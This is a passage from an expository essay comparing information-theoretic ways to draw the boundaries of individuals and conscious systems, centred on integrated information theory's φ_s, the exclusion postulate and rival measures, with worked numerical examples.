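Rajpal and colleagues conclude that at low mutation rates groups of species act as units that persist together, and that near the threshold these groups give way to single species. In a neutral version of the model, where all species interact with the same strength, they found no organization beyond pairs, which suggests that the larger groups depend on the uneven mix of helpful and harmful interactions. In the original model, the high-scoring groups of six had markedly asymmetric interactions, including predator–prey relationships.

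Dividing by the number of species corrects for size fairly well. If the species were independent, the score per species would be the average of their individual scores, and larger groups would have no advantage. A rise in the score per species from one species to six therefore suggests that the species predict their joint future better together than apart. But the division is also the reason there is a best size. Rajpal and colleagues describe an individual as a subsystem whose predictability any addition would hinder. This holds only for the score per species, because A* itself never falls as species are added.

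They justify dividing by noting that estimates of mutual information are biased as the number of variables grows. Division would not remove that bias entirely, because for their kind of estimate, which treats populations as normally distributed, the upward bias grows roughly with the square of K. With 10,000 simulations it should be small, about 0.016 bits for a group of fifteen. The more important reason to divide is the growth result, which would hold even with unlimited data.

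The sampling of groups is a greater concern. The paper reports sampling 10,000 combinations for each group size in one place, but in another describes taking up to 100,000 from a list that starts with the most abundant species. That would include all 1,024 single species, but the 100,000 groups of six could all come from the 23 most abundant. The averages for larger groups may therefore draw on more abundant species, which would favor those groups if abundant species are more predictable. The neutral version suggests this isn't the whole explanation, since the same sampling there yielded nothing beyond pairs. Because the scores are averages, the study identifies the best group size but not which particular species to draw a boundary around.

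Rajpal and colleagues also calculated the loss under a cut, but only for the cut between a single species and the rest of the ecosystem, which they represented by its total population. The simple measure of this loss subtracts the scores of the parts from the score of the whole, and it can be negative. For example, two units that always hold the same bit and never change it score 1 bit together and 1 bit each, so the loss is 1 − 2 = −1. Rajpal and colleagues mainly report a revised measure that adds back the information the parts duplicate, which raises the loss in this example to 0. In the simulations, the revised measure peaked near the threshold, at about the mutation rates where single species had the highest score per unit. At those rates, dividing by size suggests that a lone species is the best individual, while the cut suggests that it is most closely tied to the rest of the ecosystem.

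Rajpal and colleagues write that comparing scores across datasets will require proper normalization, and they point to a method by Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*. The method applies to the shared, unique and complementary pieces of information, and the paper explains why dividing each piece by the total can mislead. In one example, a target depends equally on two correlated sources, plus some noise. By their equations, complementary information is 56% of the total at the lowest noise level and 26% at the highest, although the relationship between the sources and the target is the same. Dividing by the total therefore doesn't remove the effect of the noise, and would do so only if every piece grew in proportion to the total.

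Liardi and colleagues instead generate many random systems that have the same total information as the real one, calculate the pieces for each, and report where the real system ranks among them. This method would have to be adapted to correct A* for size, because A* for the set of all units is itself the total, so every random system with the same total would tie with the real one. One could instead generate random systems with the same number of units and ask whether, for example, six species predict their future better than six randomly connected variables usually do. The set of all units would then no longer automatically have the highest score, but the ranking would depend on how strongly one chose to connect the random variables.

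## Scoring a boundary by what is lost when the system is cut

Integrated information theory also divides a candidate into parts and measures how much the division destroys. Its score, φ_s, uses interventional probabilities instead of observed ones. It is calculated for the system's current state alone, whereas A* averages over all the states the system passes through.

PyPhi's *Getting started*, the introduction to software that the theory's developers use for these calculations, has an example small enough to work by hand. It has three units, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. Every unit can influence every other, and nothing is random. If an experimenter puts the system into one of its eight states, written in the order ABC, the next state is:

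| Present state | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 100 | 010 | 011 | 001 | 000 | 111 | 101 | 110 |

The system is now in state 100.

### The environment as background

Suppose the candidate is {B, C}, so A is its environment. The theory measures the power B and C have over themselves, so it treats A as a background condition. A's value can affect how B and C behave, but A's own influence adds nothing to the candidate's score.

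To find the effects of the present state, one holds A at its present value, 1, and works out what B and C do next. Finding its causes is harder, because A may have had a different value one step earlier. Only 000 leads to the present state, 100, so A was 0. If one held A at 1 for the earlier step too, no state of B and C would lead to their present state, 00, and one would find no cause.

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, early 2023) still held the environment at its present state when calculating both causes and effects. In the version they published later that year, Albantakis and colleagues instead averaged over the environment's possible earlier states when calculating causes, weighting each by its probability given the present state of the candidate and its environment. They did this separately for each unit in the candidate, so that a shared outside influence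 could not make two units look connected.

### The cause state and the effect state

When the candidate is all three units, there is no environment. The next step is to ask how strongly the present state s points to a particular next state s′:

effect information = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

Here p(s′) is the chance of reaching s′ when every present state is equally likely. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of s′ above that chance level. The factor in front, which the theory calls *selectivity*, reduces the result when s leaves several next states open. On the cause side, c is a possible earlier state:

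cause information = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

The probability p(c | s) comes from Bayes' rule, with equal prior probability for every earlier state. The cause state is the c with the highest value, and the effect state is the s′ with the highest value. These may differ from the system's actual past and future states, which usually also depend on outside influences.

In the example, state 100 leads to 010 with certainty, and the chance level is 1/8, so the effect information is 1 × log₂ 8 = 3. The cause state is 000, also with a value of 3. Because the logarithm is multiplied by the probability, Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an *intrinsic bit*, or ibit.

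Marshall and colleagues show how noise and redundancy reduce a system's cause and effect information. Four deterministic units, each with its own rule, have 4 ibits of each. If one unit follows its rule only 60% of the time, both values fall to about 1.95. If instead it has the same rule as another unit, two earlier states could have led to the present one, and the cause information drops to 1.5 and the effect information to 3.

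The factor in front also penalizes size, which A* does not do. The two units that swapped values in the four-unit example had an A* of 2 bits, and adding the freshly tossed coin left it at 2. Their effect information is also 2, but adding the coin cuts it to 1, because the pair's next state now corresponds to two equally likely states of the trio. Each further coin halves it again.

### Choosing the cut

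A cut divides the candidate into two or more parts and severs the connections coming into each part, going out of it, or both. Severing a connection means replacing the value that the sending unit passes on with a fair coin toss and recalculating the probabilities. The direction matters when a unit receives input from the others but never influences them. Severing both directions would change that unit's behavior and make it look like part of the system, whereas severing only its outputs changes nothing, which shows that it isn't.

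The loss on the effect side is

p(s′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s) ]

where p_cut is the probability after the cut. The loss on the cause side has the same form, and a negative loss counts as zero. The theory keeps the smaller of the two, on the ground that a system must both have causes within itself and produce effects within itself.

The cut that PyPhi selects severs five of the six connections between different units and leaves only the one from A to B. Each unit's influence on itself also stays. Here is what happens to the effect state, 010:

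- A should become 0. It still has its own value, 1, but now receives coin tosses from B and C. Of the four states that begin with 1, two lead to A = 0, so the probability is 1/2.
- B should become 1. It still has its own value and A's. Both 100 and 101 lead to B = 1, so the probability is still 1.
- C should become 0. It has only its own value, and the probability is 1/2.

The cut lowers the probability of the effect state from 1 to 1/4, so the loss on the effect side is log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. The probability that 000 leads to 100 also falls from 1 to 1/4, so the loss on the cause side is 2 ibits too. PyPhi computes φ_s = 2.

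Severing only the two connections that leave C loses 1 ibit, compared with 2 ibits for the five-connection cut. The five-connection cut still counts as the least damaging, because the theory compares losses after dividing each by the largest loss that such a cut could cause in any system. Marshall and colleagues proved that this maximum is the number of connections severed, since a single coin toss can at most halve a probability. The relative loss is therefore 2/5 = 0.4 for the five-connection cut and 1/2 = 0.5 for the other. The ratio is used only to choose the cut, and φ_s is the full loss under that cut, which is 2 ibits.

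Without this division, the search would tend to pick cuts that isolate single units, because those cuts sever few connections. In a system of eight units, cutting the inputs of one unit severs 7 connections, while separating two halves in both directions severs 32. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of two large groups joined through a few bridging units, where the division allows the calculation to find the bridge.

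It can also decide where the boundary falls. Under the 2023 definitions, the candidates in the example score as follows:

| Candidate | φ_s |
|---|---|
| {A} | 1 |
| {B} | 1 |
| {C} | 0 |
| {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 0 |
| {A, B, C} | 2 |

By convention, the theory counts all of a single unit's information. Every pair scores 0 because one unit in each pair currently makes no difference to the other. For example, while A is 1 and C is 0, A will become 0 whatever B is. The whole system has the highest score, 2. Taking the smallest loss without dividing would give the whole system a score of 1, tying it with A and with B for the highest score.

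### Why adding a unit can lower the score

In this example, φ_s goes from 1 to 0 to 2 as the candidate grows from {A} to {A, B} to {A, B, C}. Integrated information can thus fall as a system grows, whereas ordinary information, like A*, never does. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) treat this as a basic difference between the two in *Shannon information and integrated information*.

One of the systems that Marshall and colleagues analyzed shows what a poorly attached unit does. Three units, A, B and C, influence one another with strength 0.3. A fourth, D, mostly influences itself, with strength 0.4, and exchanges influences of 0.2 with the other three. All four are noisy switches, more likely to be on when their inputs are on, and all are currently off. Their equations give these values:

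| Candidate | Cause information | φ_s | Share lost under the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 0.45 | 0.095 | 21% |
| {A, B, C, D} | 0.63 | 0.063 | 10% |

Adding D raises the information that the candidate has about its own cause, as one would expect from a larger system. But it also adds three weak connections that leave D. Cutting them removes only a tenth of the information, and φ_s measures only that loss, so the score falls by a third. When the four units instead form a symmetrical ring with no weak point, the cut removes 48% of the information, and φ_s is 0.34.

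Marshall and colleagues call such weak points *fault lines*. In a larger example, they placed a symmetrical cluster of five units among three loosely connected ones. As they built up the cluster one unit at a time, the cause and effect information rose at every step, but φ_s stayed low until the cluster was complete. An incomplete cluster always has a fault line, since one can cut the inputs to the newest unit without cutting a strong connection. The fifth unit closes the ring, and φ_s rises to 0.12. Adding any of the three outside units lowers it again. The highest φ_s in the example is 0.49, for one of the outside units taken alone, which has a strong influence on itself.

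So φ_s can place a boundary inside a larger system without any penalty for size, though the margin may be small. In one six-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues, a group of four units scores 0.27 and the whole network scores 0.15. They accept that an outside observer would see the six units as a highly integrated whole. They suggest that the brain may be similar, in that most of it is connected but a region towards the back of the cortex may score higher than any larger set.

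The result also depends on what units could do, not only on what they are doing. Albantakis and colleagues studied a five-unit network in which the winning set contains all five units, whether unit E is on or off. When they fixed E off so that it could no longer respond, the winning set shrank to the other four units, even though the network was in the same state as when E was merely off.

### φ_s and Φ

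The theory has a second quantity, Φ, which measures how rich the internal causal structure is in the candidate with the highest φ_s. According to the theory, that candidate is the set of units that is conscious, and Φ is the amount of consciousness it has.

To calculate Φ, one checks whether each subset of the winning units, taken together, has a cause and an effect inside the system that its parts do not have separately. The subsets that qualify, and whose causes and effects agree with those of the whole, are called *distinctions*. Two or more distinctions that concern the same units in the same states are joined by a *relation*. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. In the three-unit example, six of the seven possible subsets qualify and contribute 3.1 ibits. The 60 relations among them contribute another 17.9, so Φ is 21.0, while φ_s is 2.

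φ_s and Φ can rank systems differently. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units in which each copies the one before it, with some noise. Its φ_s is 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65, because only single units qualify as distinctions and few relations join them. The five-unit network above has a lower φ_s, 1.1, but a higher Φ, 22.3. A six-unit lattice, whose units have different but overlapping connections, has a Φ of 11,452 from 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations.

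The rule therefore does not guarantee that the winning candidate has the richest structure. Albantakis and colleagues defend this order by arguing that something must exist as one definite thing before it can have a structure. Under their argument, φ_s alone determines the boundary, so an error in φ_s would misplace the boundary even if Φ were right.

### Versions of the measure

The developers have changed the score several times. Albantakis and colleagues list the main differences between their version and earlier ones:

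| | 2008 | 2014 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of probabilities | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Earth mover's distance | Intrinsic difference |
| What counts | Causes | Causes and effects | Causes and effects |
| When the winner is chosen | Before analyzing its internal structure | After analyzing it | Before analyzing it |

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average, over all states, of the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The *earth mover's distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The *intrinsic difference*, the formula used above, takes the logarithm for a single state and multiplies it by that state's probability.

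*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presented the middle version, in which one quantity had both of the roles now divided between φ_s and Φ. Candidates therefore competed on a quantity that already took their internal structure into account. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) worked through a small system and showed that the 2014 rules could leave several equally good causes or effects, with no principled way to choose among them. The 2022–23 version has explicit rules for such ties.

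Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system needs real alternatives to make a difference to itself. A memory cell that always keeps its value has no alternatives of its own, although an experimenter could set it to 0 or 1. They therefore add a measure of the system's openness, −log₂ p(s′ | s) on the effect side, with a similar term for causes. A candidate's φ_s can no longer exceed the smaller of these two terms.

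The 2025 formula greatly changes the scores of single units. Treated as an isolated unit, the ant that stays as it is, carrying or idle, with probability 0.9 scores 0.76 under the 2023 formula and 0.15 under the 2025 one. An ant that stays with probability 0.75 scores 0.44 and 0.42, so the more reliable ant no longer scores higher. Mayner and colleagues calculate that the highest score a single unit can now get is 0.427, at a probability of 0.744.

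This can remove or move a boundary. In the three-unit example every transition is certain, so under the new formula every candidate scores 0 and there is no longer a winner. Mayner and colleagues also revisit a pair of units that each tend to switch on only when both are already on, and ask whether to treat them as two units or merge them into one larger unit. In an earlier paper, with the noise level at 0.05, the merged unit scored higher. Under the new formula it wins only when the noise is above 0.096, so at 0.05 the two separate units win. The set of parts inside the boundary is the same, but in the theory the maximum also determines the grain of the units.

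Other boundaries do not change when the new term is added. Mayner and colleagues reanalyzed a six-unit system that had scored highest as a single whole under the 2023 formula, and it still does. When they added noise, the system eventually broke into pairs, but at that noise level the new term does not affect the score.

Treating perfect reliability as a fatal defect rather than a strength is a large change. In 2023 Albantakis and colleagues wrote that systems need very effective interactions to grow, and cited the nearly deterministic behavior of neurons as a point in favor of the brain. Mayner and colleagues now stress the risk of too much reliability and cite evidence that neural systems work between rigid order and randomness. They suggest that openness can reappear at a coarser grain, since one state of a group of neurons covers many detailed patterns that may develop differently. That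 is plausible for the brain, but the location of the winning system then depends on a quantity that nobody has measured there.

### Rival measures, and the claim that only one fits

Other researchers have started from the same idea, that a whole should carry more information than its parts, and reached different formulas. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies the possible measures by how they split the system (5 options), which probability distributions they compare (12), and how they measure the difference between those distributions (7). Of the 420 combinations, only a handful have the few attractive properties Tegmark required, and some of those are identical.

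*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six such measures on simulated networks of eight nodes, in which each node's value depended on its own and the others' past values plus random noise. No two measures agreed consistently across all analyses. Only some seemed to reflect *dynamical complexity*, in which the parts of a network are both specialized and coordinated.

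The study predates the current form of φ_s, and it directly shows disagreement only about scores, not boundaries. But a maximizing rule depends only on how a measure ranks the candidates. If two measures rank networks differently, they probably also rank the overlapping parts of a single network differently, and so lead to different boundaries.

Defenders of the theory reply that they do not pick a measure from a list but derive it from the properties of experience. Albantakis and colleagues cite a proof that the intrinsic difference is the only way of comparing two probability distributions that meets three conditions:

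- It is zero exactly when the system makes no difference.
- It rises when the system grows without adding noise, and falls when the system grows without adding signal.
- It concerns one particular state, not an average over states.

Accepting the conditions rules out the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the earth mover's distance, which the theory once used. The condition about growth is the contentious one, because it builds in the penalty for added noise that makes φ_s behave so differently from A*.

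The proof also covers only one step of the calculation. It does not determine which cuts to allow, how to treat the environment, what to divide by when comparing cuts, or whether to keep the smaller of the cause and effect values. For these, the developers rely on broader principles, such as "nothing exists more than the least it exists". They changed two of these steps after adopting the intrinsic difference as uniquely correct. They revised the treatment of the environment during 2023 and added the limit on φ_s for lack of alternatives in 2025, still using the same intrinsic difference. A unique formula for comparing distributions has therefore not produced a unique φ_s. Albantakis and colleagues list as an open question whether the translation from axioms to postulates is "sound and unique".

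The reply is also limited to consciousness, because the conditions are justified by claims about what experience is like. A biologist asking whether an ant or its colony is the individual has no reason to accept them as conditions on organisms, and would have to defend the choice of φ_s over its rivals on other grounds.

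## Overlapping and nested candidates, and the exclusion postulate

Several candidates usually have a positive φ_s, and many of these share units. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three noisy units. A and B together score 0.17, all three units score 0.13, and A alone scores 0.06. Integrated information theory accepts only the pair as a system, although one could instead accept all three candidates as nested systems.

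### Why overlapping candidates have to compete

The theory holds that every experience is definite. Someone looking at a room, for example, experiences the scene in front of them, not just its left half, and doesn't experience the wall behind their head. Albantakis and colleagues infer from this the exclusion postulate, which is that the physical basis of an experience must be definite too, consisting of one particular set of units and no smaller or larger one.

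The exclusion postulate requires a definite set of units but doesn't specify which one. To choose it, integrated information theory adds a principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most". The theory uses φ_s to measure how far a set of units exists as one thing, so the set with the highest φ_s is chosen. The argument is that if a set is granted existence because its score is highest, every set that overlaps it should be denied existence for the same reason.

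Tononi once left the question of overlap more open. After the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel criticized the ban on overlap in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts* (2012), a reader replied by quoting an earlier note in which Tononi described an alternative called superposition. Under superposition, any set with positive integrated information is conscious, even if it contains a subset with far more. Tononi leaned towards exclusion because each of us seems to have a single, sharply bounded consciousness. He also cited binocular rivalry, in which a person who sees a different picture with each eye experiences the pictures in turn. But rivalry only shows that the experience people report holds one picture at a time, and there might be no way for a smaller, overlapping experience in the same brain to be reported.

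### Dividing a universe into complexes

The theory's name for a winning set is a *complex*, and one universe of units can contain many. Marshall and colleagues find them as follows:

1. Calculate φ_s for every set of units.
2. Accept the set with the highest score as a complex.
3. Discard every candidate that shares a unit with it.
4. Repeat with the candidates that remain.

They apply this to the eight-unit network with the symmetrical cluster of five. The network has 255 candidates, of which the single unit F scores highest, at 0.49. Discarding every set that contains F leaves 127 candidates, and the cluster {A, B, C, D, E} scores highest among them, at 0.12. Only three candidates then remain, all built from G and H, and the pair {G, H} scores highest, at 0.06. The network therefore contains three complexes. Choosing the cluster eliminates its subsets, such as {C, D, E}, the larger sets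 that contain it, and sets that overlap it only partly, such as {A, B, H}.

Marshall and colleagues also describe a complex as a system that scores higher than every candidate overlapping it, but their procedure accepts some systems that don't meet this description. Suppose {A, B} scores 3, {B, C} scores 2.5, {C, D} scores 2, and everything else scores 0. The procedure accepts {A, B}, discards {B, C}, and then accepts {C, D}, although {B, C} overlaps {C, D} and scored higher. If the score of {A, B} fell to 1, {B, C} would become a complex and {C, D} would stop being one. Whether C and D form a conscious system can therefore depend on A and B, even though the two pairs share no units. Albantakis and colleagues call scoring higher than every overlapping candidate a sufficient requirement, which allows for such cases.

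When one candidate lies inside another, either the part or the whole can be a complex, but not both. Suppose an ant colony had a φ_s of 0.3, each of its ants had 0.2, and no other set scored as high as the colony. The colony would be conscious and the individual ants would not. Now suppose one ant scored 0.4 instead. That ant would be a complex, which would rule out the whole colony but not the rest of the colony, since the rest shares no units with the ant. If the rest scored 0.29, more than any other remaining set, it would be the next complex. The one ant and the rest of the colony would then each be conscious, but the other ants would not be conscious individually.

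The parts of a complex can still be its units, and a unit may itself be a group of smaller things, as a neuron is a group of molecules. Albantakis and colleagues require a unit to have a higher φ_s than any subset of its own parts. It doesn't need a higher φ_s than the larger sets that contain it, because in their view a unit doesn't exist as an entity in its own right. So a neuron can be a unit of a conscious brain without being conscious itself.

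The same principle applies to grain, the level of detail at which a system is described. A neuron's firing over a tenth of a second could be described with two states (some spikes or none), with four, or with 256, but the principle selects only one of these descriptions. The same units in a brain therefore cannot support both an experience that unfolds over milliseconds and another that unfolds over minutes. Marshall and colleagues fix the grain in advance in their examples, which therefore show only the choice among sets of units.

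### When candidates tie

If two overlapping candidates tie for the highest score, Marshall and colleagues regard neither as definite, and each excludes the other. The procedure drops both and continues. Tied candidates that don't overlap any other tied candidate all become complexes.

When overlapping candidates tie, a rule meant to find what exists most can accept something that exists much less. Suppose {A, B} and {B, C} both score 3, {A, B, C} scores 1, and nothing else has a positive score. The procedure drops both pairs and accepts the trio, which exists only a third as much as either pair by the theory's own measure. If {A, B} scored 3.001, the procedure would accept it instead. Exact ties should be rare among real neurons, whose connections vary continuously, but they arise easily in small symmetrical models.

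When possible causes or effects of a candidate tie, the tie goes to the one that gives the higher φ_s in the current theory. The 2014 rules left these ties open. If the φ_s scores are also equal, as in Marshall and colleagues' four-unit system with a duplicated rule, the boundary is the same whichever cause or effect is used.

The choice could still affect what the experience is like, because the complex's distinctions must agree with the chosen cause and effect. Moon argued in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019), while the 2014 rules were still current, that the exclusion postulate leaves the quality of experience underdetermined. The later rule answers that criticism more clearly for the boundary than for the content of the experience.

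### A small change in wiring

Two units are enough to show how suddenly the winner can change. Let A and B be noisy switches of the kind Marshall and colleagues use, with their noise setting of 3, and let both be off. Each switch responds to a weighted sum of its own state and the other's, with weights that add up to 1. When the two agree, each repeats their shared state with probability 0.95, whatever the weights. When they differ, each keeps its own state with a probability that rises with the weight it gives itself. Their equations yield these values:

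| Weight on own state | Chance of keeping own state when they differ | φ_s of A or B alone | φ_s of the pair | Complexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.38 | {A, B} |
| 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.35 | {A} and {B} |

An observer would need a long record to tell the two networks apart, yet the first contains one conscious system and the second contains two. At a weight of about 0.58, A, B and the pair have equal scores. Because the pair overlaps both A and B, the procedure drops all three candidates, and the network contains no complex.

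The outcome also depends on how the theory breaks ties between cuts. Severing one of the two connections between A and B removes half as much as severing both, so the two cuts have the same loss per severed connection and tie. The theory then uses the larger loss. If it used the smaller one, the pair would score 0.19 and 0.18 in the two rows, and A and B would be separate complexes in both.

Schwitzgebel raised this kind of objection against an earlier version of the theory. One score either exceeds another or doesn't, so there must be an exact point at which growing integration in a larger group ends the consciousness of its members. He imagined an election with so many ballot measures that one extra vote makes the electorate integrate more information than any voter does, and all the voters become unconscious. He also imagined a tiny conscious organism becoming part of someone's brain,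 causing the person to lose consciousness but still behave normally and report experiences.

The current theory avoids both examples as he stated them. Albantakis and colleagues note that φ_s is zero unless every unit can influence every other, at least indirectly. Votes influence the count but the count doesn't influence the votes, so the electorate's φ_s would be zero. In the other example, the organism would eliminate only candidates that contain it. The rest of the brain would remain a candidate, and if it worked much as before, the person could stay conscious.

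Both examples can be fixed, though. Voters who react to one another's choices as results come in do influence one another in both directions. And if organisms that each had a higher φ_s than the brain replaced every neuron, removing them would leave no brain to be a candidate.

In the discussion below the post, a reader suggested that voters and the electorate could both be conscious because they operate on different time scales, milliseconds for voters and days for the electorate. Schwitzgebel answered that this would also allow a separate consciousness to arise when two people talk, which Tononi had wanted to rule out. The reader went back to Tononi's text and concluded that it also rules out overlap across time scales.

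A defender can fairly reply that the number of systems is a whole number, so any rule that gives a definite count has to jump somewhere. The scores change smoothly, by about 0.03 in the example. The jump matters more in a theory of consciousness, where it means that someone's experience ends, than in biology, where reclassifying an ant and its colony is a minor inconvenience.

Schwitzgebel's underlying premise is that beings with similar behavior, reports and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious. Under integrated information theory, that premise is false because consciousness depends on causal structure instead of behavior. But the causal structure hardly changes in the two-unit network either, so rejecting the premise doesn't remove the difficulty.

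### Whether a definite experience requires a maximum

According to Moon, it is unclear how the exclusion axiom, which concerns experience, relates to the exclusion postulate, which concerns physical systems. For example, if a region of the brain and the whole brain each had an experience, both experiences would be definite, because each would contain exactly what it contains. Definiteness implies that every experience has a border, but it doesn't prevent two experiences from sharing neurons or require the border to fall where φ_s is highest.

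The principle of maximal existence has to bridge that gap. Albantakis and colleagues present it as a good explanation, not as something that introspection reveals. Its main attraction, as Zaeemzadeh and Tononi point out, is that it fixes the border without appeal to anyone's convenience, whereas an engineer can choose which units count as a communication channel. This is an advantage over a threshold, which someone has to choose. But avoiding that choice doesn't require taking the maximum over all overlapping candidates. A rule that kept every set scoring higher than its own subsets and supersets would need no threshold either, and it would allow partial overlap.

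Saying that one candidate exists the most suggests that its rivals exist somewhat less, yet under the theory they do not exist as conscious systems at all. In the three-unit network at the start, the trio is also irreducible, with a score of 0.13. If irreducibility is what makes a set of units one thing, the trio seems to qualify, and the theory needs a further reason to limit existence to one candidate.

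Schwitzgebel reports that Tononi gave two reasons for the exclusion postulate: Occam's razor and the apparent absurdity of a third consciousness arising when two people talk. Schwitzgebel doubts both. It is often unclear whether a whole is an unnecessary entity if its parts are already accepted. Few people who accept that a proton and an electron exist would call the hydrogen atom they form superfluous. And anyone who accepts that a photodiode, a simple light detector, is slightly conscious has already given up the intuition that would rule out a faint group consciousness.

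Exclusion also makes consciousness depend on what lies outside a system. Suppose A and B form a complex, and someone connects them to further units in a way that leaves the pair's own φ_s unchanged but gives the larger set a higher one. The pair then stops being conscious, although its power over itself has not changed. This is hard to reconcile with the theory's first axiom about the character of experience, that it exists for the one who has it. A supporter could answer that the pair no longer exists as a separate entity, so nothing remains whose consciousness depends on anything outside it. That answer assumes the exclusion postulate, and so cannot be used to defend it. Allowing overlap would avoid the problem but would imply many more conscious systems than expected.

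### Individuals inside individuals

Biologists have less reason to insist on a single candidate. Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals inside individuals, and they assume that individuality comes in degrees and can appear at any level of organization. They propose to keep every division into system and environment that meets their criteria. One can then check which familiar categories, such as organelles, cells and organisms, the procedure has recovered.

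Their example of viruses shows that candidates can overlap without being nested. A virus carries few genes and needs the cell's machinery to reproduce. Krakauer and colleagues regard the active parasite in an infected cell as consisting largely of components that the host's genes encode, so on this view the virus and the cell share many parts. Under a rule like the exclusion postulate, at most one of them could be an individual.

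Choosing the inclusion criteria is harder. Organismal individuality, A*, is monotone, so if a set meets a minimum score, every set containing it does too. Among the four units used earlier to compare corrections for size, a minimum of 2 bits would admit the swapping pair {a, b}, but also that pair with either or both of the unconnected units. Keeping nested individuals therefore requires a score that can fall when unconnected units are added to a candidate, such as the loss under a cut.

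Even with such a score, the result depends strongly on how overlapping candidates are handled. Suppose {A, B}, {B, C}, {C, D} and {A, B, C, D} score 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and every other set scores 0.

| Rule | Candidates kept |
|---|---|
| Highest score overall | {A, B} |
| Higher than every candidate sharing a unit | {A, B} |
| Accept the highest, discard overlaps, repeat | {A, B}, {C, D} |
| Higher than every subset and superset | {A, B}, {B, C}, {C, D} |
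| Higher than every set that differs by one unit | all four |
| Score above 1 | all four |
| Score above 2 | {A, B}, {B, C} |

Keeping only the highest-scoring candidate would leave a single individual in the world, which biologists would not accept. Keeping every candidate above a threshold permits any kind of overlap, but the list depends on the threshold chosen. Keeping each candidate that scores higher than its nearest neighbors needs no threshold and still allows nesting, but it would accept candidates that lead by a tiny margin, so measurement noise could create individuals.

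Earlier versions of integrated information theory were closer to the middle of the table. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), a study of simulated creatures, defines a complex as a set that scores at least as high as every set inside it and higher than every set containing it. Partly overlapping sets are not compared with each other. The text also mentions small complexes with high scores inside larger ones with low scores, but the formula rules these out because the larger set would have to score at least as high as the smaller one. They would be possible if a complex only had to score higher than the sets containing it.

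### Considering every region at once

Doubrovinski's theory traces an object in a cellular automaton by the effects of disturbing it. In the final version, nobody has to choose the object, because the theory starts from every finite region. It records which regions transmit their disturbances to which later ones, without selecting one region as the winner.

This record is nested. If every disturbance of a region can be worked out from a later region, so can every disturbance of its parts, at a threshold raised by the number of bits needed to describe the whole region given the part. The descendants of a part can therefore be found inside the descendants of the whole. This is not guaranteed if only most disturbances of the region can be worked out, because those of a part may then be worked out in some states of the rest of the region but not in others. Doubrovinski considers a nested answer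 appropriate because cells live in organisms and organisms in colonies.

Doubrovinski's treatment of exact copies shows which overlapping regions the theory still has to reject. Two identical copies of a pattern have the same contents, so no measure of those contents can show whether they are one individual or two. Doubrovinski uses intervention to separate them, counting them as distinct if a disturbance of one never reaches the other.

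He demonstrates this with the *parity rule*, under which a cell on a square grid becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbors are 1, and 0 otherwise. The information in any pattern that fits in a square of side q spreads outward in four directions. By step q there are four separate individuals, and at every later step that is a power of two, each holds an exact copy of the original.

Half of the eastern copy and the complementary half of the western one together have as many cells as the original and determine it completely, so by size and information alone this combination is as good a descendant as a real copy. Doubrovinski calls it a *chimera*. He excludes it by requiring a region to be connected, meaning that one cannot split it into parts that are unable to affect each other in one step. Integrated information theory would similarly reject a chimera, because separating its halves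 would destroy no information.

Doubrovinski's theory still uses a threshold, but he varies it and asks over what range a feature survives. The split into four individuals persists over a range of about q² bits, the information content of the original square, or roughly 100 bits for a pattern of ten by ten cells. He treats the length of this range as a degree of individuality. The proof includes constants of unspecified size, which could be as large as the range itself for small patterns.

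Recording every region yields far more regions than anyone would call individuals, so Doubrovinski defines *autonomy* to mark the interesting ones. A region is autonomous if disturbances to it reach some later region in full, while disturbances to the cells immediately around it contribute almost nothing there. Autonomy serves as a boundary, and Doubrovinski calls a scale preferred if autonomous regions of that size exist for long periods and over a wide range of thresholds.

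He then proves that the parity rule has no preferred individuals. The rule is additive, so flipping a cell flips the same later cells whatever else is on the grid. The influence of the surroundings therefore depends only on the shapes of the two regions and the time between them, not on the pattern. A square containing an elaborate design is no more autonomous than an empty square of the same size.

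Doubrovinski also calculated the leak for a four-by-four square of cells and the ring of cells around it. None of the ring's information reaches the square's eastern descendant after 8 or 16 steps, but 12 bits reach it after 9 or 17. The square is therefore autonomous only at isolated moments, and so is every other square of that size.

The proof is a useful check because a rule that copies everything alike should not favor any pattern, and a procedure that always selects a winner would have trouble giving that result. The proof does not show that autonomy can pick out the right regions where individuals do exist. Doubrovinski tried two simple ways of building a boundary, and neither worked. If the membrane consists of ordinary cell states, a random disturbance of the region almost always breaks the membrane too. If the membrane is part of the law, made of cells that never change or influence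 anything, it divides the grid into disconnected pieces that can be found without a measure of information. A real test would need a membrane that repairs itself after damage, and constructing a rule with such membranes is one of his open problems.

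## The cost of searching for the maximum

The largest network in which Marshall and colleagues found complexes has eight units, which gives 255 candidate sets of units, few enough for a computer to score one by one. Adding units multiplies the number of candidates and makes the large ones slower to score, because there are more ways to cut them.

### Counting candidates and cuts

A system of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 candidates. The number of ways to choose a candidate and split it in two is (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2. Each unit can lie outside the candidate, in its first part or in its second, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements. Removing those with an empty part leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, and halving this counts each split once.

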